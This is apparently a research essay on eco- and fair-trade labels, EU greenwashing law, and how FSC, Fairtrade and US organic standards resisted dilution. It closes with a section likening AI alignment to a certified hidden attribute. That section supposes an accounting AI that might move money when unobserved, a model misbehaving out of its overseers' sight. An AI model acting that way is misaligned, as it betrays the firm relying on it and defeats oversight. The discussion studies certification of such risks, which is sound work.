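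If people work out what a label means from its name, they will do the same with a name that a company has just made up. They may also understand that "Fair Trade" concerns farmers' pay without knowing that the scheme sets a minimum price for coffee, or that a cooperative may sell only a tenth of its crop on those terms. Harbaugh and colleagues' theory of label confusion concerns this more detailed knowledge, which recognition surveys do not measure.

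Honest certifiers have more at stake in whether shoppers can tell a certified mark from a company's own logo, but the evidence on this is indirect. In Hiscox's shop experiments, sellers' own signs affected sales about as much as the Fair Trade label did, and buyers in Etilé and Teyssier's laboratory market sometimes paid extra for claims that nobody had verified. Neither result proves that shoppers confuse the two, but both fit the view of Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who told Personal Care Insights, in *EU Green Claims Directive withdrawal threat sparks political backlash and NGO warnings*, that consumers "are not equipped to identify greenwashing".

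### Whether exposure destroys trust

Campaigners and officials often argue that false claims ruin the market for honest ones. The same trade publication cites the market research firm Innova, which found that half of consumers worldwide were deeply concerned about greenwashing by beauty brands. Surveys cannot show whether the argument is right, because concerned consumers can keep buying the same products. A better test is how sales change after a false claim is exposed.

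The tuna market is one such test, although the public there learned of a harmful practice rather than a false label. Tuna lost market share to other canned foods after the dolphin video and regained about as much under the dolphin-safe label. Teisl and colleagues' data cover canned tuna as a whole, so the fall cannot have been just a shift between brands.

The Volkswagen scandal comes closer to greenwashing. In September 2015 American regulators revealed that the company had fitted diesel cars it advertised as clean with software that cut emissions only during official tests, which drivers could not have noticed. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich, Fan and colleagues, 2023) found that the scandal also reduced American sales of the German brands BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, and lowered their companies' share prices. Buyers evidently held Volkswagen's fault against other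 carmakers because they were German too. A shared label could link producers of food or wood in the same way, but the study did not test this.

Other evidence counts against a general collapse in trust. The largest American organic fraud became public years ago, yet LendingTree's price survey still found a large premium on organic produce in 2026. The number of companies licensed to trade FSC wood also grew after 2022, a period that includes the *Deforestation Inc.* investigation. Both comparisons are crude, because the fraud involved animal feed while the survey covered fruit and vegetables, and companies' demand for licences may have little to do with what shoppers believe. Still, if exposure destroyed trust in a label outright, we would expect some sign of it in these figures. Many shoppers probably never hear of the frauds.

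"Destroys" is therefore too strong, but the damage can spread beyond the guilty firm, which weakens the incentive to stay honest. Suppose 1,000 producers share a label that earns each a premium of 20 a season, and a scandal cuts the premium by a tenth. Together they lose 2,000 a season, but the producer who caused the scandal loses only 2, plus any penalty the standard owner imposes. If cheating saves a producer 5 a season, the fall in the premium alone will not deter it.

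Researchers could measure this effect for eco-labels by comparing sales of honestly labelled goods in regions where the local press covered a fraud heavily and in regions where it did not. A survey taken after a scandal would be a weaker test, since the questions remind people of the fraud.

### What Directive 2024/825 bans

The EU's legal response is the *Directive (EU) 2024/825 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which has applied since 27 September 2026. It amends an older law against unfair commercial practices. Under that law, an authority that wanted to stop a misleading green claim generally had to argue, case by case, that the claim would lead an average consumer to a different purchase. The directive puts several practices on a blacklist, so that they are illegal without any such argument:

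- displaying a sustainability label that neither rests on a certification scheme nor comes from a public authority
- making a generic environmental claim without proof of excellent environmental performance
- making a claim about a whole product or business when it is true only of a part
- claiming, on the strength of carbon offsets, that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on the climate

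The directive defines a sustainability label as any voluntary trust mark or quality mark that promotes a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics. The law firm Cooley names Fairtrade and FSC among the labels this definition covers. The certification scheme behind a label must publish its requirements and be open on fair terms to every trader willing and able to meet them. The scheme's owner must consult experts and stakeholders when writing the rules, and must be able to suspend or withdraw the label when a trader breaks them. A third party independent of both the owner and the trader must monitor compliance.

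Words such as "green", "eco-friendly" and "biodegradable" are generic claims when used without an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), a company can still use such a word if its product has the EU Ecolabel, has a similar national label that a member state officially recognises, such as Germany's Blue Angel, or reaches the top grade under another EU law, such as class A for energy use. The label or grade must cover the specific claim. A top energy grade supports "energy efficient", but the EU Ecolabel does not support "biodegradable" if its criteria for that product don't require biodegradability. Organic food is an exception because the EU's organic law takes precedence and allows the word "organic" on food that meets its rules.

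The ban on generic claims covers phrases such as "climate-friendly packaging" but not specific claims, such as a statement that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources. The company must still be able to support a specific claim.

The ban on offset claims is based on the difference between avoiding emissions and paying for a reduction elsewhere. An airline may not call a flight climate neutral on the grounds that it finances a reforestation project, though it may advertise the project itself if the advertising isn't misleading. The ban covers only claims about products, so if the airline says its whole business is neutral thanks to offsets, an authority must still assess that claim individually.

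Authorities can decide what shoppers understand without surveys. The European Commission stresses that the "average consumer" is a legal benchmark, not a statistical one, so a court can rely on its own view of what a reasonably observant person would expect. This makes cases cheaper to bring, but the court may be wrong about how people read labels.

### Late national laws and the first effects

An EU directive reaches companies through national laws, and many countries missed the deadline of 27 March 2026 for passing theirs. On 28 May the Commission opened proceedings against 20 of the 27 member states for not reporting complete legislation, according to the law firm Linklaters. Mayer Brown reports in *The EU Directive On Empowering Consumers For The Green Transition* (2026) that by mid-November eight states, including Spain, Poland and Sweden, had still notified no measure, and France had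 not finished its law. Denmark had adopted its law in May 2025. Hungary notified its measure on the day the rules began to apply. The same green claim on a packet of coffee may therefore be banned outright in one country and subject only to the older, case-by-case rules in another.

The rules allow no transition period, so they also cover goods already on the shelves. National authorities agreed on a common approach to this old stock in June 2026. They expect companies to correct websites and advertising and, where feasible, to put stickers over banned claims, according to the National Law Review's *New EU Green Claims Rules Are Now Live*. Germany gave companies further relief a few days before the rules began to apply. Until September 2028, its courts must consider whether an order against such goods would be proportionate.

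In Germany, competitors, trade associations and consumer groups do much of the enforcement and can demand that a company stop making unlawful green claims (Cash Online, *EmpCo-Richtlinie gestartet*, 2026). Fines can reach 50,000 euros, or 4 percent of yearly turnover for companies that take in more than 1.25 million euros. The environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe says it will keep spot-checking companies and take violators to court (*DUH begrüßt neue EU-Richtlinie EmpCo gegen Greenwashing*).

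This rule is far easier for rivals to enforce than an organic standard. To check whether a competitor's tomatoes are organic, they would need access to its greenhouses, but they can simply look up whether its label has published rules and an outside certifier.

A French court took the directive into account before it applied, according to the law firm BCLP in *Approaching Green Claims* (2026). In October 2025 the court ruled against the oil company TotalEnergies for telling consumers of its ambition to become carbon neutral by 2050. The directive now requires companies to support such promises about the future with a detailed plan and regular checks by an independent expert.

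The first reported reactions by companies are changes of wording. Lufthansa renamed its "Green Fare" the "Impact Fare" (*The Green Claims Directive Is Dead*, Legal 500, 2026). FSC withdrew one of its marks from all licence holders and now requires its on-product label to show FSC's web address and the type of product (FSC, 2025). Neither change is evidence about aircraft emissions or logging.

Some companies may now give buyers less information than before. A maker of certified organic and fair-trade clothing used to call its garments recyclable because they are made of unmixed natural fibres. Now it says that it "thinks in cycles", taz reports. This is much vaguer than the old claim, which was apparently true of the fabric. One firm is weak evidence about the whole market, but fear of fines gives honest companies a reason to drop claims they could have supported.

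### The Green Claims proposal

Part of that fear comes from a gap in the law. Companies must be able to support their claims, but the directive does not specify in detail what evidence is enough. *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* (Gros, 2026) describes firms that may no longer make unfounded claims but have no clear way to prove true ones. One authority might accept a manufacturer's own calculation of emissions per bottle, while another might demand a study of the bottle's whole life cycle.

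The Commission proposed a second law, the Green Claims Directive, in March 2023 to fill this gap. It would have required companies to base claims on recognised scientific evidence and have accredited verifiers approve them before using them in marketing. Parliament and the member states' governments each adopted a position in 2024. In June 2025, shortly before the last round of talks, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal (Fortuna, 2025, *Commission moves to withdraw greenwashing proposal in another blow to Green Deal*). The talks were called off within days, although the Commission then said it had not formally withdrawn the proposal.

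The dispute was mainly about firms with fewer than ten employees, which make up about 96 percent of companies in the EU. The centre-right European People's Party objected to the burden on these firms. According to Personal Care Insights, members of Parliament replied that they had already agreed to exempt them. Exempting so many firms would have left a large number of claims unchecked, though these firms account for a much smaller share of sales than of companies.

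On 4 November 2026 the Commission listed the proposed Green Claims Directive among the proposals it intends to withdraw within six months, saying it did not expect enough support from national governments within a reasonable time (Jones Day, 2026, *EU Commission Abandons Plans For The Green Claims Directive*). According to *ESG Update* (Loyens & Loeff, 2026), the proposal stays formally pending until the Commission completes the withdrawal procedure, and it was still pending going into December 2026. The bans in Directive 2024/825 remain in force whether or not the proposal is withdrawn. A week after the announcement, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would carry those bans over into a revised consumer law (Miljö & Utveckling, *EU behåller regler mot greenwashing*).

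### Unaudited labels and lenient ones

The Green Claims proposal, if it became law, would also deal with lenient labels by allowing new private schemes only if they showed higher environmental ambition than existing ones and obtained approval in advance (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Questions and Answers on European Green Claims*). Directive 2024/825 contains no such test. The European Commission confirms that each scheme sets its own requirements, and the scheme's owner may be the company that prints the label on its goods, as only the verifier has to be a separate legal entity.

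A supermarket chain could found a label called "Green Forest" for its own garden furniture, consult a few experts, and publish rules that ban logging in national parks and little else. If it lets competitors join, and a certification company visits the suppliers and confirms that they obey the rules, the label meets the directive's definition of a certification scheme. A strict label from a farmers' association would not meet the definition if the members inspected one another without an independent verifier, however careful they were.

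| Label | Independent check | Strict rules | On the blacklist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own logo, nobody checks it | No | Unknown | Yes |
| Farmers who inspect one another | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Green Forest" | Yes | No | No |
| A strict label with lenient certifiers | On paper | Yes | No |
| A label that an EU government created | Not required | Unknown | No |

On an ordinary package, the word "green" would be a generic claim and need proof of excellent performance. The European Commission explains that the ban on generic claims does not apply when the word is part of a label, as in the supermarket's "Green Forest". It adds that this should not give companies a safe haven, because an authority can still act against a label that misleads shoppers. But the authority would have to argue the individual case, as under the old law, and show that shoppers expect more from "Green Forest"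 than the label's rules deliver.

The blacklist bans companies from presenting as a special feature something that the law already requires of every product in the same category on the EU market. This sets a low standard for labels, because one that only restated those requirements would risk breaching the ban, but one with slightly stricter criteria would not.

The directive also leaves most of the problems with auditors unsolved. A verifier must be competent and independent according to recognised standards, but the definition does not specify who chooses or pays it, how often it visits, or how much it has to find. FSC's certifiers are legally separate from the companies they audit, yet Isman found a threefold difference in how many violations they report. The directive covers only what companies tell consumers, unless a country extends the rules to trade between businesses. Without that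 extension, other laws apply when a timber trader misstates a volume on an invoice to a furniture factory.

The main gain for shoppers is that, in countries that enforce the rules, a sustainability label should now be backed either by published requirements and an outside verifier or by a public authority. This removes logos that companies could print without published requirements or outside checks, but it may not reduce the number of labels by much. Even if all 230 labels with very weak or no verification disappeared, about 120 would be left, and some of the weak ones can survive by hiring a separate verifier. In Harbaugh and colleagues' example, thirty labels of unknown strictness were enough to make each one almost uninformative. A single shelf has fewer labels than that, but shoppers who want to know whether a label is strict still have to read its rules.

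## Histories of strict labels that faced lenient rivals

The EU directive allows an industry to create an audited label with easy rules. American timber companies did this in the 1990s, soon after environmental groups helped set up FSC, and the labels for fair-trade coffee and organic food have faced similar pressure to loosen. The lenient label did not simply drive out the strict one in any of these markets, so their histories offer a rough test of what keeps a label strict. These histories mostly cover the written rules, because researchers know much less about how the audits of rival labels compare.

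### FSC and the timber industry's label

The Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) began as a programme of the American Forest & Paper Association, the industry's trade body. It certifies forests in the United States and Canada and takes part in PEFC. *Differences between the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI)* (Fernholz, Bowyer and colleagues, 2011) reports that 56 million acres in the United States were certified under SFI and 34 million under FSC. But 3,855 American companies held FSC certificates for trading wood, against 895 for SFI. This suggests that forest owners tended to prefer the industry's label, while companies closer to the shopper preferred FSC's.

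Scholars disagreed for years about whether competition between the two labels had raised or lowered standards. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020) found in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* that many of these scholars were measuring different things. The paper distinguishes a standard's scope (which issues it addresses), its prescriptiveness (how many of those issues have mandatory requirements) and its performance level (how strict each requirement is).

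For example, both standards addressed old-growth forest in 2010, so they did not differ in scope on this issue. SFI asked companies to support and take part in plans or programmes to conserve old growth. FSC was more prescriptive because it prohibited logging in any never-logged stand of three acres or more, with exceptions for tribal land. Extending the ban to stands of one acre would have raised only FSC's performance level.

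Judge-Lord and colleagues compared FSC and SFI on 48 social and environmental issues between 2008 and 2016. The two programmes had similar scope, which hardly changed except that both added carbon emissions in 2010. Both became more prescriptive, and FSC's increase was larger. FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, whereas many of SFI's may have benefited the companies that followed them.

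The result counts against a simple race to the bottom, but it has limits. Counting mandatory requirements gives a trivial rule as much weight as an expensive one, and Judge-Lord and colleagues could not combine the performance levels into a single score. They also left out auditing and enforcement. In 2010, FSC replaced nine regional American standards with a national one. If the regional standards already contained some of the "new" requirements, the change for the forests they covered was smaller than the comparison suggests.

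### Clearcuts, streams and the cost of a rule

A clearcut is an area where loggers cut down nearly all the trees at once. SFI's 2010 standard set a single national limit on clearcut size, an average of 120 acres. Fernholz and colleagues report that FSC's limits varied by region.

| Forest | FSC limit on openings in 2010 |
|---|---|
| Ozarks | 2 acres if no trees are left standing |
| Appalachia | 10 acres if no trees are left standing |
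| Pacific Coast | Average of 40 acres, none above 60 |
| Plantations in most regions | Average of 40 acres and none above 80 if no trees are left standing |
| Lake States, Northeast, Rocky Mountains, Southwest | No number, but enough live trees must remain to resemble natural disturbance |

SFI's 120-acre limit on clearcuts is weaker than it looks because it applies to their average size. A company that makes nine clearcuts of 90 acres and one of 390 meets it exactly. The Georgia Forestry Commission's *Comparing Certification Standards in the U.S* notes that some landowners use 250 acres and that they have no maximum unless state rules set one. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Coming to a Store Near You* (2001) gave 120 acres as SFI's guideline, so SFI did not lower the figure in the following decade.

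This helps to reconcile SFI's shift to more prescriptive rules with Fischer and Lyon's model, in which an industry label loosens when it competes with an NGO's. The model is about how much improvement a label requires, and SFI's requirement on clearcuts stayed the same.

Campaigners often simplify the comparison. An opinion piece published by BuildingGreen contrasts clearcuts of 120 acres under SFI with about 40 under FSC. That is accurate for the Pacific Coast average but not for the four regions where FSC had no figure. Comparing a different rule could even make SFI look stricter. SFI required trees on a clearcut to be at least three years old or five feet tall before the company cleared the land next to it, although a company could use another method. In natural forests, FSC had such a numerical rule only on the Pacific Coast.

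The strictness of a label's rules on logging near streams can affect a company's finances. FSC's American standard sets regional requirements for streamside zones, where logging is restricted to keep soil out of the water and preserve shade. SFI required companies to protect streams and follow their state's recommended practices, but set no national width for these zones. A 100-foot strip on each side of a stream covers about 24 acres per mile. An owner who must leave most of the trees there gives up much of that timber, while one who needs only a protection programme may give up little.

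SFI's standard listed topics for logger training courses, including safety, employment law and business management, while FSC asked only that owners hire well-qualified contractors. Such training may benefit the industry by reducing accidents and wasted wood. FSC's limit on converting forest to other uses, by contrast, could make owners give up income. They could convert less than 2 percent of the certified area in five years, even if a developer offered far more than the timber was worth, while SFI set no numerical limit.

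FSC US (2025) compares its old standard with an approved revision that tightens some rules and loosens others. Every certificate holder must now set aside at least 10 percent of the forest for conservation, where the old standard had no general minimum. The revision also adds planning for climate change and many more rules on workers. But it requires somewhat less rigorous evidence from owners who want exceptions to the regional limits on openings and streamside zones. Owners can now use some highly hazardous pesticides if their own risk assessment supports it, where they used to need special permission from FSC International. Plantations on land cleared between 1994 and 2020 can qualify if the owner remedies the harm, even if that owner was responsible for the clearing. The old standard excluded those owners. FSC US attributes some of the changes to FSC's international rules and others to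 its own board's response to comments, so competition with SFI is not necessarily the cause.

### How fair trade split

In fair trade, the lenient rival came from inside the movement. Transfair USA, which licensed the Fairtrade label in the United States, had an informal policy of not working with companies that bought less than 5 percent of their goods on fair-trade terms. Harris recounts that it made an exception for Starbucks in 2000, after activists had pressed the company to sell fair-trade coffee. Only 1 percent of Starbucks' coffee met the standard at the time, but the share later passed 10 percent, and Starbucks came to buy about a third of all Fairtrade coffee imported into the United States. The exception brought farmers large sales but made the label dependent on one company.

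Jaffee and Howard (2009), in *Corporate cooptation of organic and fair trade standards*, argue that the success of organic food and fair trade attracted large companies, which then helped write and renegotiate the standards to protect their profits and usual practices. In later work on coffee, Jaffee argued that this co-optation happens mainly through the dilution of standards, which lets companies get the same label for doing less.

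In September 2011 Fair Trade USA, formerly Transfair, announced that it would leave the international Fairtrade system at the end of the year. The Center for Global Development (2011) identified coffee plantations as the key issue. The international system certified coffee only from smallholders' organisations, and Fair Trade USA wanted to include plantations with hired workers, as well as smallholders who belonged to no cooperative. According to TriplePundit, the two sides also disagreed about a proposal to lower the minimum share of fair-trade ingredients in labelled products from about 20 percent to 10 percent.

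Fair Trade USA argued in *Why We Parted Ways with Fair Trade International* that the existing rules were inconsistent. Fairtrade already certified plantations that grew bananas, tea and flowers. *Is My Fair Trade Coffee Really Fair?* (Elliott 2012) reports that 81,500 hired tea workers were in the scheme in 2010, but no hired coffee workers could qualify. Paul Rice, the head of Fair Trade USA, said in The Nation's *The Brawl Over Fair Trade Coffee* that excluding the "poorest of poor" put the movement "on moral thin ice".

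The evidence from Costa Rica supports part of this argument, since certifying cooperatives brought pickers no detectable gain. But it does not show that pickers would gain from certifying plantations, where a manager would have to pass the money on. Fairtrade tries to ensure this by requiring that plantation workers be organised and help decide how to spend the premium.

Critics replied that cooperatives could not compete with plantations for the same buyers. Producers' organisations condemned the decision, and their alliance complained in World Tea News' *Fair Trade USA Splits with FLO* that nobody had consulted them. Merling Preza, who headed a Latin American network of producers, agreed that plantation workers' rights needed defending but thought governments and the International Labour Organization should do it.

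The dispute depends largely on whether demand for labelled coffee grows with supply. In the earlier example of free entry, each of twelve cooperatives sold a quarter of its coffee under the label and gained $2,000 a year after certification costs. Suppose plantations now add as much coffee as the cooperatives grow, and buyers want no more labelled coffee. If every producer sells the same share of its crop under the label, that share falls to an eighth, and each cooperative loses $500 a year. If the plantations' lower costs and larger volumes persuade supermarkets to double their orders, the share returns to a quarter, each cooperative again gains $2,000 a year, and the plantations' workers may benefit too.

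Fair Trade USA expected demand to grow and aimed to double its impact by 2015. It defended its record in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Fair Trade* by claiming to have helped more than 1.5 million farmers in twelve years. That count does not measure how much each farmer gained, which was very little in de Janvry and colleagues' data.

### Two fair-trade labels after 2011

Both labels survived. Elliott reports that Fair Trade USA kept the international standard for smallholders' organisations and still accepted certificates from Fairtrade's certifier, so the same bag of coffee could qualify under either label. Fair Trade USA later extended its label to clothing factories and fisheries. American shoppers now had two fair-trade marks with different rules, a situation in which Harbaugh and colleagues expect each mark to be less informative.

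Fairtrade International continued to certify coffee only from smallholders' organisations and set up its own American branch, Fairtrade America. The branch's *Fairtrade Businesses Lead Sustainability Push Into 2026* (2026) reported American sales of over a billion dollars in the year to March 2025. American brands paid about 9 million dollars in Fairtrade Premium in 2024, so the premium was roughly one cent per dollar shoppers spent, though the two figures cover slightly different periods. The estimate leaves out any gain from the minimum price.

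The international label has also tightened some of its rules. Its minimum price for washed Arabica, the main kind of coffee it covers, rises from $1.80 to $2.00 a pound in December 2026, according to *Fairtrade Strengthens Safety Net for Coffee Farmers* (2026). When Fairtrade announced the change in July, the market price had been above $2.00 since March 2024, so the new minimum would have made no immediate difference. From 2027, a revised standard for fruit and vegetables closes a loophole. FreshPlaza's *Fairtrade merges fruit and vegetable standards for 2027* explains that some traders might offer to buy on Fairtrade terms only if the producer also sold them ordinary fruit at a discount. If a trader pays $2 extra on 100 boxes and takes $2 off another 100, the producer gains nothing, even though every Fairtrade box meets the minimum price.

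A rule can also weaken if it stays the same while prices rise. Fairtrade's premium on cane sugar has been 60 dollars a tonne since the 1990s, while American consumer prices have roughly doubled. According to *25 Percent Premium Increase Sweetens the Deal for Cane Sugar Farmers* (2026), the premium will rise to 75 dollars in July 2028, which restores only part of the lost value.

The stricter label survived, which shows that a large member's exit need not force the rest to follow. Its survival does not refute Jaffee's argument, since Fair Trade USA did dilute what an American fair-trade label guaranteed about coffee. To judge whether the split helped more people than it harmed, researchers would need to compare farmers' and workers' incomes under both labels, because sales figures don't show how the split affected those incomes.

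### One legal definition of organic

Private certifiers and state governments in the United States once had different rules for organic food. The Organic Foods Production Act of 1990 required the Department of Agriculture to write one national standard. Once the standard took effect, a company that wanted easier rules had to persuade the department, Congress or the courts to change what "organic" meant for everyone, because it could no longer start a lenient organic label.

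The department's first draft, in 1997, left open whether organic farmers could use genetically modified crops, sewage sludge and irradiation. It drew more than 275,000 public comments, most of them hostile, and the final rule excluded all three. In early 2003 Congress let farmers sell livestock as organic even if it had eaten ordinary grain, provided that organic feed cost more than twice as much. Organic companies and consumer groups campaigned against the change, and Congress repealed it within about two months.

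Much of the argument since then has been about which substances to permit. Organic farmers may use natural substances unless the rules prohibit them, and synthetic ones only if they appear on a national list. The department can add a synthetic substance to the list only if a 15-member board of farmers, processors, environmentalists, consumer advocates and others recommends it. In 2005 Arthur Harvey, a blueberry grower from Maine, won a court ruling that the law did not allow synthetic substances to be used in processing organic food. Congress amended the law the same year to allow those on the list.

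Listed substances come up for review every five years. Until 2013, a substance needed the support of two thirds of the board to stay on the list, so six of the 15 members could have it removed. The department then reversed the default, while the seats on the board and the criteria for judging a substance stayed the same. A substance now stays on the list unless two thirds of the board, or ten members, vote to remove it.

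The dispute over soil-less growing concerns what organic farming is. Hydroponic growers raise crops such as tomatoes or berries in water or containers and feed them dissolved nutrients. Supporters say that crops grown without prohibited fertilisers or pesticides meet the purpose of the rules and can use less water. Opponents answer that organic farming began as a way to build fertile soil, and the 1990 law requires crop farmers to foster soil fertility. In 2010 the board recommended against allowing hydroponics, but the department did not adopt the recommendation. In 2017 the board rejected a ban by eight votes to seven, and in 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the department's position. The European Union generally requires organic crops to grow in soil connected to the ground below.

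A berry from a hydroponic greenhouse and one from a field can therefore carry the same American seal, and a shopper cannot tell them apart. The law ended competition between organic labels, but strict and lenient producers now compete under the same one. Some strict producers have responded by leaving the label or adding another. Eden Foods, an American food company, explained in 2006 why it did not use the government's seal. Since 2018 the Real Organic Project has revived competition between labels by offering an additional, stricter one to farms that already hold an organic certificate and grow in soil.

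Jaffee and Howard treat the organic disputes as another case of corporate influence on standards, but the record only partly fits that account. The large changes that drew public attention, such as the 1997 draft, mostly failed, while changes in permitted substances and voting procedures lasted. But some organic farmers, as well as companies, wanted looser rules on individual substances because they depend on those substances.

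### Six explanations of lasting strictness

People who study or run labels have proposed several safeguards against dilution. The table shows how each fared in the three cases.

| Proposed cause | Forestry | Fair trade | US organic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided voting power | Three FSC chambers, each with a veto | Half the votes for producers from 2011, but the American member left | A mixed board whose advice the government can often ignore |
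| Published audits | FSC publishes reports, and some violations still go unpunished | Not a general practice | Not a general practice |
| Large buyers' commitments | A building standard favoured FSC | Large coffee companies accepted looser terms | Large companies supported looser rules in several disputes |
| Campaigners who compare labels | Active throughout | Did not stop the split | Defeated the 1997 draft, lost on hydroponics |
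| Legal control of the term | None | None | Yes, since the 1990 law |
| Power to expel certifiers | Under both FSC and SFI | Standard owner has its own certifier | Yes, held by the government |

Divided voting power has the best claim to having kept labels strict, because it makes rules hard to loosen. FSC's companies cannot loosen a rule unless the environmental and social members agree. But a veto protects lenient rules as well as strict ones, and FSC's economic chamber used its veto in 2022 to block the tracking of volumes. A veto also doesn't stop a dissatisfied member from leaving. Fair Trade USA resigned from Fairtrade in 2011, the same year that producers gained half the votes in Fairtrade's general assembly. Giving producers more votes did not always make the rules stricter. Elliott describes a reform from that period that reduced the core requirements for certification and gave producers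 more say over the rest. The American organic board shows that the default outcome when a vote fails can matter as much as who votes.

Large buyers can keep a strict label in business. The LEED building scheme gave credit only for wood certified by FSC. Fernholz and colleagues report that in 2010 members of the council that owns LEED voted down a proposal that might have opened the credit to other schemes. But in 2016 the council introduced another route to the credit that SFI wood could use. Large coffee buyers had the opposite effect. Starbucks received the label on easier terms than the informal policy allowed. The coffee company Equal Exchange took out a full-page newspaper advertisement asking Green Mountain, the largest buyer of fair-trade coffee, to stop supporting Fair Trade USA. A buyer's commitment probably helps most when the buyer pays little of the cost. The building council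 writes rules for other people's buildings, whereas a coffee roaster pays the higher price itself.

Campaigners give ordinary shoppers comparisons of labels that they would otherwise lack. The Natural Resources Council of Maine (2013) contrasted FSC's rule that logging may not exceed growth with SFI's looser planning requirements, and the Sierra Club compared how the two labels protect old-growth forest. Forest Policy Pub's *SFI “Greenwashing” Complaint Filed with Federal Trade Commission* (2013) records that critics also took their case to the US consumer protection agency. SFI became more prescriptive while such groups were criticising it, but the timing alone does not show that they caused the change. The organic disputes suggest that campaigns work best on simple, alarming questions. The use of sewage sludge on vegetables provoked far more people than the voting rule for permitted substances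 did. Campaigners mostly compare written standards, so a label with strict rules but weak audits could satisfy them.

Fairtrade International owns the trademark on its logo but could not stop Fair Trade USA from using the words "fair trade". The organic law prevents this kind of imitation by controlling use of the word "organic", but it also lets Congress loosen the rules for every farmer with one vote. Such a law may be impossible to write if the parties cannot agree on a definition. Harris reports that French officials, retailers and fair-trade groups tried from 1999 to write a national legal framework for fair trade but had failed by 2005 because they disagreed over how far to dilute the standard. They published a non-binding manual instead. Fairtrade has kept its minimum price without any such law, so a label can stay strict without legal control of the term. The hydroponics case suggests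 that legal control is not enough to keep rules strict.

Published audits and the power to expel certifiers are weaker explanations because they concern whether producers follow the rules, not how strict the rules are. FSC's published reports let outsiders find violations that auditors had treated leniently, but this did not by itself make the auditors stricter. FSC and SFI both rely on accredited independent certifiers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs*, so supervision of certifiers cannot easily explain why the two programs' standards differ. Supervision can even favour leniency. In 2002 a Massachusetts certifier refused an organic certificate to an egg producer whose hens could use porches but not open ground. The Department of Agriculture overruled the certifier, and a federal court later held that it had no right to appeal.

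### How little three cases can prove

Six causes that may each be present or absent can combine in 64 ways, and three cases cover at most three of those combinations. If two causes always occur together, as FSC's voting system and its published audits do, we cannot tell from the cases which one matters. A cause could also be essential but only in combination with another. For example, campaigners might achieve nothing where a large buyer has no reason to listen to them.

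The choice of cases also biases the evidence toward labels that survived. FSC, Fairtrade and the American organic seal are all large and well known, and each still had a recognisable standard after decades of competition. Few histories cover strict labels that lost their members and closed. Suppose 30 labels divided voting power and 27 of them collapsed. A researcher who studied only the three survivors would find that all of them had divided voting power, and might conclude that this was why they survived.

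"Strict" does not mean the same thing in each case. Judge-Lord and colleagues counted requirements on 48 issues and found that FSC stayed strict, but in Isman's data some FSC certificates were much easier to keep than others, depending on the auditor. Nobody has scored the fair-trade or organic rules by a similar count.

*Private regulation, public policy, and the perils of adverse ontological selection* (Grabs, Auld and Cashore) identifies five approaches to studying private rules that reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Someone who studies companies' strategic choices might see Fair Trade USA's departure as an attempt to serve producers and buyers whom the old rules excluded. Someone who studies corporate power might see it as a way to fit the label to what large coffee companies wanted, and the 2011 rules are compatible with both readings.

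A stronger test would score many labels' rules on the same issues each year, including labels that later disappeared, and compare the scores before and after a rival entered. It would also need each label's audit results, which most standard owners do not publish.

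## How far AI alignment resembles a certified attribute

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims that its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching. A firm that buys an AI model to keep its accounts can measure the model's speed and error rate, but cannot see whether it would still follow instructions if it had an unobserved chance to move money. Performance is therefore largely an experience attribute, whereas alignment, like organic farming, stays hidden from the buyer. If the comparison holds, the evidence on labels should help predict what certificates for AI can achieve.

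### What insiders know about a model

Cihon and colleagues made this comparison early, in 2021. They class an AI system's fairness, and its safety against rare threats, as credence attributes because outsiders can establish them only from many observations. A rejected loan applicant cannot tell whether the system is biased, but an organisation that collects thousands of its decisions can. They class the way a company developed the system as a Potemkin attribute because verifying it takes inside information.

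Alignment is clearly a credence attribute, but it is less clear whether it is a Potemkin attribute. A tomato contains no record of how the farmer grew it. An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, so whatever makes the model aligned or misaligned is in the product. But nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims from its weights, so an outside expert who wants to know more needs the developer's training records and internal tests, much as an organic inspector needs access to the farm.

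The comparison with food begins to fail because even an AI developer may not know whether its model is aligned, and can sincerely believe that it is when it isn't. An organic farmer knows whether she sprayed, and economic models of labels mostly assume such a seller, who knows the truth and may be tempted to hide it. A higher premium or a heavier penalty can stop a producer from cheating, but it can correct an honest mistake only by giving the developer a reason to test more. A heavy penalty might even discourage testing if the developer would have to report what it found.

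Because technical criteria date quickly, Cihon and colleagues suggest that certificates should emphasise lasting features of the developer, such as ethics training for staff. An auditor can check such features, but a company with well-trained staff can still release a misaligned model, which would be an example of means-ends decoupling. Cihon and colleagues also doubt that anyone could usefully certify AI systems that match or exceed people in many fields, because people might be unable to make the corrections an assessment found necessary. Certification might then help only during development, while people are still in control.

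### When few users understand a truthful certificate

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models a market in which AI certificates are always true but only some users understand them. The paper is a preprint that has not gone through peer review, and it covers reliability (how often a model makes mistakes), not alignment.

In the model, each of two developers chooses whether to sell an ordinary AI model or a reliable one. The reliable one costs more to build and to run, and it is slower. Its developer can pay for a certificate, and paying more makes the certificate clear to more users. Users who understand it take the reliability into account, while the rest notice only price and speed. The average user therefore values the reliable model above the ordinary one by

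λ · v − ℓ

where λ is the share of users who understand the certificate, v is what the reliability is worth to a user, and ℓ is the cost of the delay.

Suppose two developers split a million users equally, and each charges 10 dollars a month for an ordinary model that costs nothing to run. Each earns 5 million dollars a month. A reliable model would spare each user mistakes worth 12 dollars a month, but its delay would cost the user 1 dollar and running it would cost the developer 2, so the net gain would be 9 dollars per user. If only a quarter of users understand the certificate, the average user values the reliable model at just 2 dollars more than the ordinary one. Its developer can then charge 12 dollars and keep half the market, but the extra 2 dollars only cover the running cost and leave nothing to pay for building the model.

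The table applies the paper's formulas to this example. For simplicity, it assumes that the certificate is free and that a fixed share of users understand it.

| Users who understand the certificate | Most a developer would pay per month to offer the only reliable model | Most that one reliable model is worth to society per month |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0 | $4.5 million |
| 50% | $1.05 million | $4.9 million |
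| 100% | $3.45 million | $5.6 million |

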